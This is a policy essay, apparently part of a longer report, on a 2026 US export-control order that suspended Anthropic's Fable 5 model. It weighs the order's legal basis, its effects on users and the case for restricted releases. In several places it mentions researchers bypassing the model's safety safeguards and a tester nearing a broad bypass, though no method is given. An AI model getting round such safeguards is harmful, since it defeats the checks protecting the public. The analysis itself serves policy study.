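Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding. It said the bypass was narrow, the flaws were minor and already known, and other models could find them too. In later tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risks beyond those of models already available. More than 80 security executives and experts asked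 the government to lift the order, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

Anthropic and officials may have been thinking about different risks. Anthropic's tests concern what the Amazon researchers obtained, and its case looks strong on that point. Officials may have worried more about what a better bypass would unlock, since Fable 5 had all of Mythos 5's abilities behind its safeguards. On launch day, a tester at Britain's AI Security Institute had reported "substantial progress" towards a broad bypass. Anthropic said nobody had yet achieved one, but expected somebody eventually would.

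Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often, and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The company promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Within three weeks, the government had a fix and a promise of cooperation. It could not have compelled either under the voluntary reviews in Executive Order 14409. Whether it needed to shut the model down to get them depends on whether Amodei had already refused, as Sacks claims.

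### An export letter instead of a registry

Officials didn't need a registry to know about Fable 5, because they had helped test its safeguards before its launch, but that early access didn't prevent the dispute. The government had no law written for stopping a model and instead used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

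It's unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't, because the user receives an answer, never the model's weights or source code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Officials could reply that a rival can collect huge numbers of answers and train its own model on them, a method called distillation. But the export rules already tolerate a similar risk by letting a company in the United States give foreign nationals the machine-readable version of a program, from which a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code.

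The letter's stated grounds were also an odd fit for the order. One was a rule on military intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the order barred citizens of every foreign country, including allies. The other was a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security (Mayer Brown, 2026). The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which probably made a ruling on the main question less likely.

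Doubts about the law didn't delay the order. Kessler said such a letter doesn't need the sign-off from other departments that a licence application gets. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, complied the same evening but objected in writing. One congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

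### Lists of permitted users

Lutnick's annex differs from most of the lists described so far because it names users. The government decides who is on it, and everyone on it gets the same model. This suits an ability that is useful for both defence and attack, since a bank and a thief could use the same model to search the bank's software for flaws. But it relies on each approved organisation to control its staff and accounts, and it does little about harm that a model causes by itself while an approved user is running it.

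Lutnick reserved the right to change the annex "at any time". He lifted the controls on 30 June, but the government still had influence over the partner list, because Anthropic continued to coordinate with it over which other American and foreign Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

The government issued no public order on GPT-5.6. News reports said the Trump administration had approved the first customers, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described them only as a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Sharing names is less than seeking permission, although two weeks after the Fable 5 order, OpenAI would probably have dropped any customer that officials objected to. The company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

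The preview included both OpenAI's most capable new model and Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI described as competitive with GPT-5.5. The public could already use GPT-5.5, so holding Terra back for two weeks can't have denied them much capability, though it may have kept prices higher for some customers.

In July, CNBC reported that new partners in Glasswing and in Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, would need explicit government approval. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, which relays the report, a new federal programme called Gold Eagle would make those decisions. A White House official denied that the government provides "approvals for AI releases" and called participation voluntary. The report and the denial could both be true, because officials who choose a model's first users haven't necessarily approved its release, but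 the distinction makes no difference to a hospital that wants the model.

The government hasn't published its list of trusted partners or the criteria for joining it. Fortune (2026) reported in August that much of the industry did not know them either. This sort of list can work in secret because only the developer has to check it, but the secrecy prevents anyone else from checking whether officials favour some companies over their competitors. Representative Lori Trahan complained of "No law. No process. No oversight." Her bill would create a formal procedure.

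*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September the White House also wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute could test them. The British testers had found weaknesses in Fable 5 within hours of getting access. If they start later, they may find some weaknesses only after a new model has been released to the public.

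### Where Fable 5's users went

The best data on use come from Hua (2026), *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, which tracked the public GitHub pull requests of 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and Anthropic's programming tool normally records which model helped write it.

| Period | Share of these developers' Claude-assisted pull requests that named Fable 5 |
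|---|---|
| Fable 5's first three days | 82.3% |
| Suspension | 0.9% |
| 2–15 July, after its return | 26.9% |

During the suspension, 74.6 percent named Opus 4.8, the next best Claude model. In the theory section's formula, c was close to 1 because checkers stopped practically all use, and r was close to 0 because hardly any of that use came back by another route.

The first figure overstates normal demand because the sample consists of developers who used Fable 5 on those days. The July figure may be low because some developers had settled on Opus 4.8, or because Fable 5 had returned with a filter that interrupted coding, a weekly usage cap and, after 7 July, extra charges on most plans. Hua's percentages leave out work done with other companies' models, so they can't show how many people left Anthropic.

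Losing Fable 5 had little visible effect on these developers' work. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the launch, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, and estimated that having Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from a 1.4-point fall to a 4.3-point rise. Merging is a weak test of quality, because developers approved 95 percent of a sample of these pull requests themselves. More than nine in ten pull requests were already being merged, which left little room for improvement. Still, a large loss of productivity would probably have shown up in at least one of these measures.

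Traffic through OpenRouter gives a rough idea of how usage shifts between companies. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, calculates that Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 percent in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6 percent in the last full week of June. The share of GLM models, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, rose from zero to 6.7 percent. The post concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

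The data don't support that conclusion very well. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 during the suspension, and a good, cheap model would have gained users anyway. GLM's starting share can't have been zero, because the post's own daily figures for an older GLM model come to between 1 and 2 percent of traffic. Anthropic's total traffic fell only about 5 percent from Fable 5's launch week and was still higher than in the week before the launch. Some customers surely tried GLM-5.2 because of the shutdown, but Anthropic kept most of its traffic.

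There were thus good substitutes for ordinary programming, but the gap was wider for hacking. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can build working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5, 38.1 for Opus 4.8 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2. Substitution usually weakens a list, but here it suited the government, because most users moved to a model that was nearly as helpful for their work and considerably worse at attacking computers. However, Opus 4.8 could still reproduce the behaviour that had set off the order.

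### Why the shutdown was so complete

The Pentagon took 220 days to remove Claude from its systems, but Anthropic could turn off Fable 5 worldwide in an evening, even for customers who used it through another company's cloud. So few companies make the leading hosted models that officials could invite most of them to one White House meeting in August. If a hundred companies made comparable models, a single government letter would achieve much less.

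The shutdown was also hard to evade because it was broader than the government had ordered. People get around OpenAI's block on China partly because resellers can open accounts in permitted countries. If Anthropic had managed to bar only foreigners from Fable 5, resellers would presumably have used American accounts in the same way, but the model was off for everyone, so they had no access to resell.

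Lawful users lost access to Fable 5, including Americans whom the order didn't cover. A British member of parliament complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had been cut off overnight. Some businesses may have relied on Fable 5 without knowing it, and Greenberg Traurig advised clients to look for software that had switched to the newest model automatically. Hua's figures suggest that programmers lost little by going back to Opus 4.8, but they don't cover security teams, which had more reason to need the stronger model. The order also took Mythos 5 away from Glasswing's defenders for two weeks, and for longer if they were outside the United States.

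Repeated shutdowns would probably work less well, because the first gives customers a reason to keep a second supplier ready and foreign governments a reason to pay for models that Washington can't turn off. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the British defence think tank RUSI expects restrictions to push other countries towards open-weight models, and points to British and European plans for models of their own. Such plans take years and often fail, so American officials will probably keep their leverage over hosted models for some time.

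### Theft, internal use and foreign models

Export law applies more clearly to a model's weights than to its answers, because someone who receives the weights has the technology itself. But a licence requirement restrains only people who would apply for a licence. A thief who copied Mythos 5 could run it anywhere, without Anthropic's filters, and neither a model list nor a user list would recover the copy. The useful controls are physical and digital security at the developer. According to Axios, the government's August framework for its voluntary reviews would keep models under review in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who used them.

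A list of permitted users can do more to limit distillation. Copying a model through its answers requires sending it many questions, and a developer can watch a hundred known customers far more closely than millions of anonymous ones. This protection ends when the model goes on general sale.

Inside Anthropic, the June order cut off foreign employees' access, but their American colleagues could apparently carry on. A restriction based on nationality would do little to prevent a company from using a dangerous model to speed up its own research. The August framework addresses that risk more directly by limiting employees' access during the 30-day review, but officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. A developer could therefore use a new model internally for months, restrict access for 30 days and then put the model on sale.

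Foreign and open models are largely outside these arrangements. Axios reported that the framework covers only closed models and explicitly does not restrict open ones after release. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in the same week in July that CNBC reported the new approvals for partners. Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test, though it was weaker at hacking. Lutnick had no comparable way to delay it, though *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that China could restrict future generations of its own companies' models.

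### The case that restriction buys useful time

Project Glasswing offers the best evidence that a restricted release can help defenders. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares public records of software flaws at 13 large American members with those at Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic doesn't allow to use its models. After the April launch, the members' disclosures more than doubled relative to those of the Chinese firms. Disclosures of the most serious flaws rose by about 150 percent, and the members fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

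Mosk found no sign that publishing flaws helped attackers, although it can. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the members' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms. The fall came mainly from flaws that attackers were already using when the company announced them. These are the most dangerous kind because no repair exists yet.

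The share of flaws that were exploited fell because more flaws were disclosed, while the number exploited did not change. For example, if a firm's disclosures rose from 1,000 flaws to 2,500 and attackers used 14 each time, the share would fall from 1.4 percent to 0.56 percent without the firm having prevented any attacks. The finding does show that the increase in disclosures didn't cause a surge in attacks, but not that attacks became rarer. Mosk's data also don't cover whether customers installed the repairs.

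The study also measures how much defenders gained from having the model, but not how much they gained from attackers lacking it. The members might have found the same flaws after an open release, but they would have been racing attackers with the same tool, and it seems unlikely that they would have done as well. The lead over the best Chinese models, then four to seven months on cyber skills, was probably long enough for large software companies to find and fix many flaws.

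Anthropic created the original Glasswing list without a government order. Someone who thinks the list was useful could still want officials to run the next one, because a developer under commercial pressure might open access too early, and a voluntary list binds only the company that writes it.

### The case that it does not

The shutdown of Fable 5 is a much weaker example than Glasswing. If Anthropic's tests are right, several other models, including one with published weights, could have produced the reported results. The shutdown affected paying customers and defenders most. No published evidence shows that the order stopped an attack, though a prevented attack would be hard to see from outside.

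The nineteen-day suspension also covered only about an eighth of the period in which restricting Fable 5 could have kept its abilities scarce. That period ended when Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model with comparable hacking skills, came out about 148 days after Anthropic's June launch. The suspension's most useful result was the new filter, which may have made the remaining weeks safer. Anthropic could probably have trained the filter while Fable 5 stayed on sale, with some risk that a more serious bypass would appear before it was ready.

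*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who compares the order with American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which largely failed to keep the technology from spreading. The comparison fits open-weight models well but hosted models less well, because a foreign programmer could copy an encryption program, while Fable 5's users never had a copy of the model.

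RUSI adds that how dangerous an attacker is depends only partly on access to the newest model. In late 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and its own software tools to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. Weak passwords and slow patching would have helped such a group whatever model it used. A government that spends months deciding who may have Mythos 5 could neglect those weaknesses, though it could also work on both at once.

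The evidence supports short, selective releases to defenders more than sudden shutdowns. A shutdown would be easier to justify if no other available model had the ability in question and defenders already had the access they needed to prepare. The June order met neither condition, because other available models could produce the behaviour that prompted it and the order cut off Glasswing's members.
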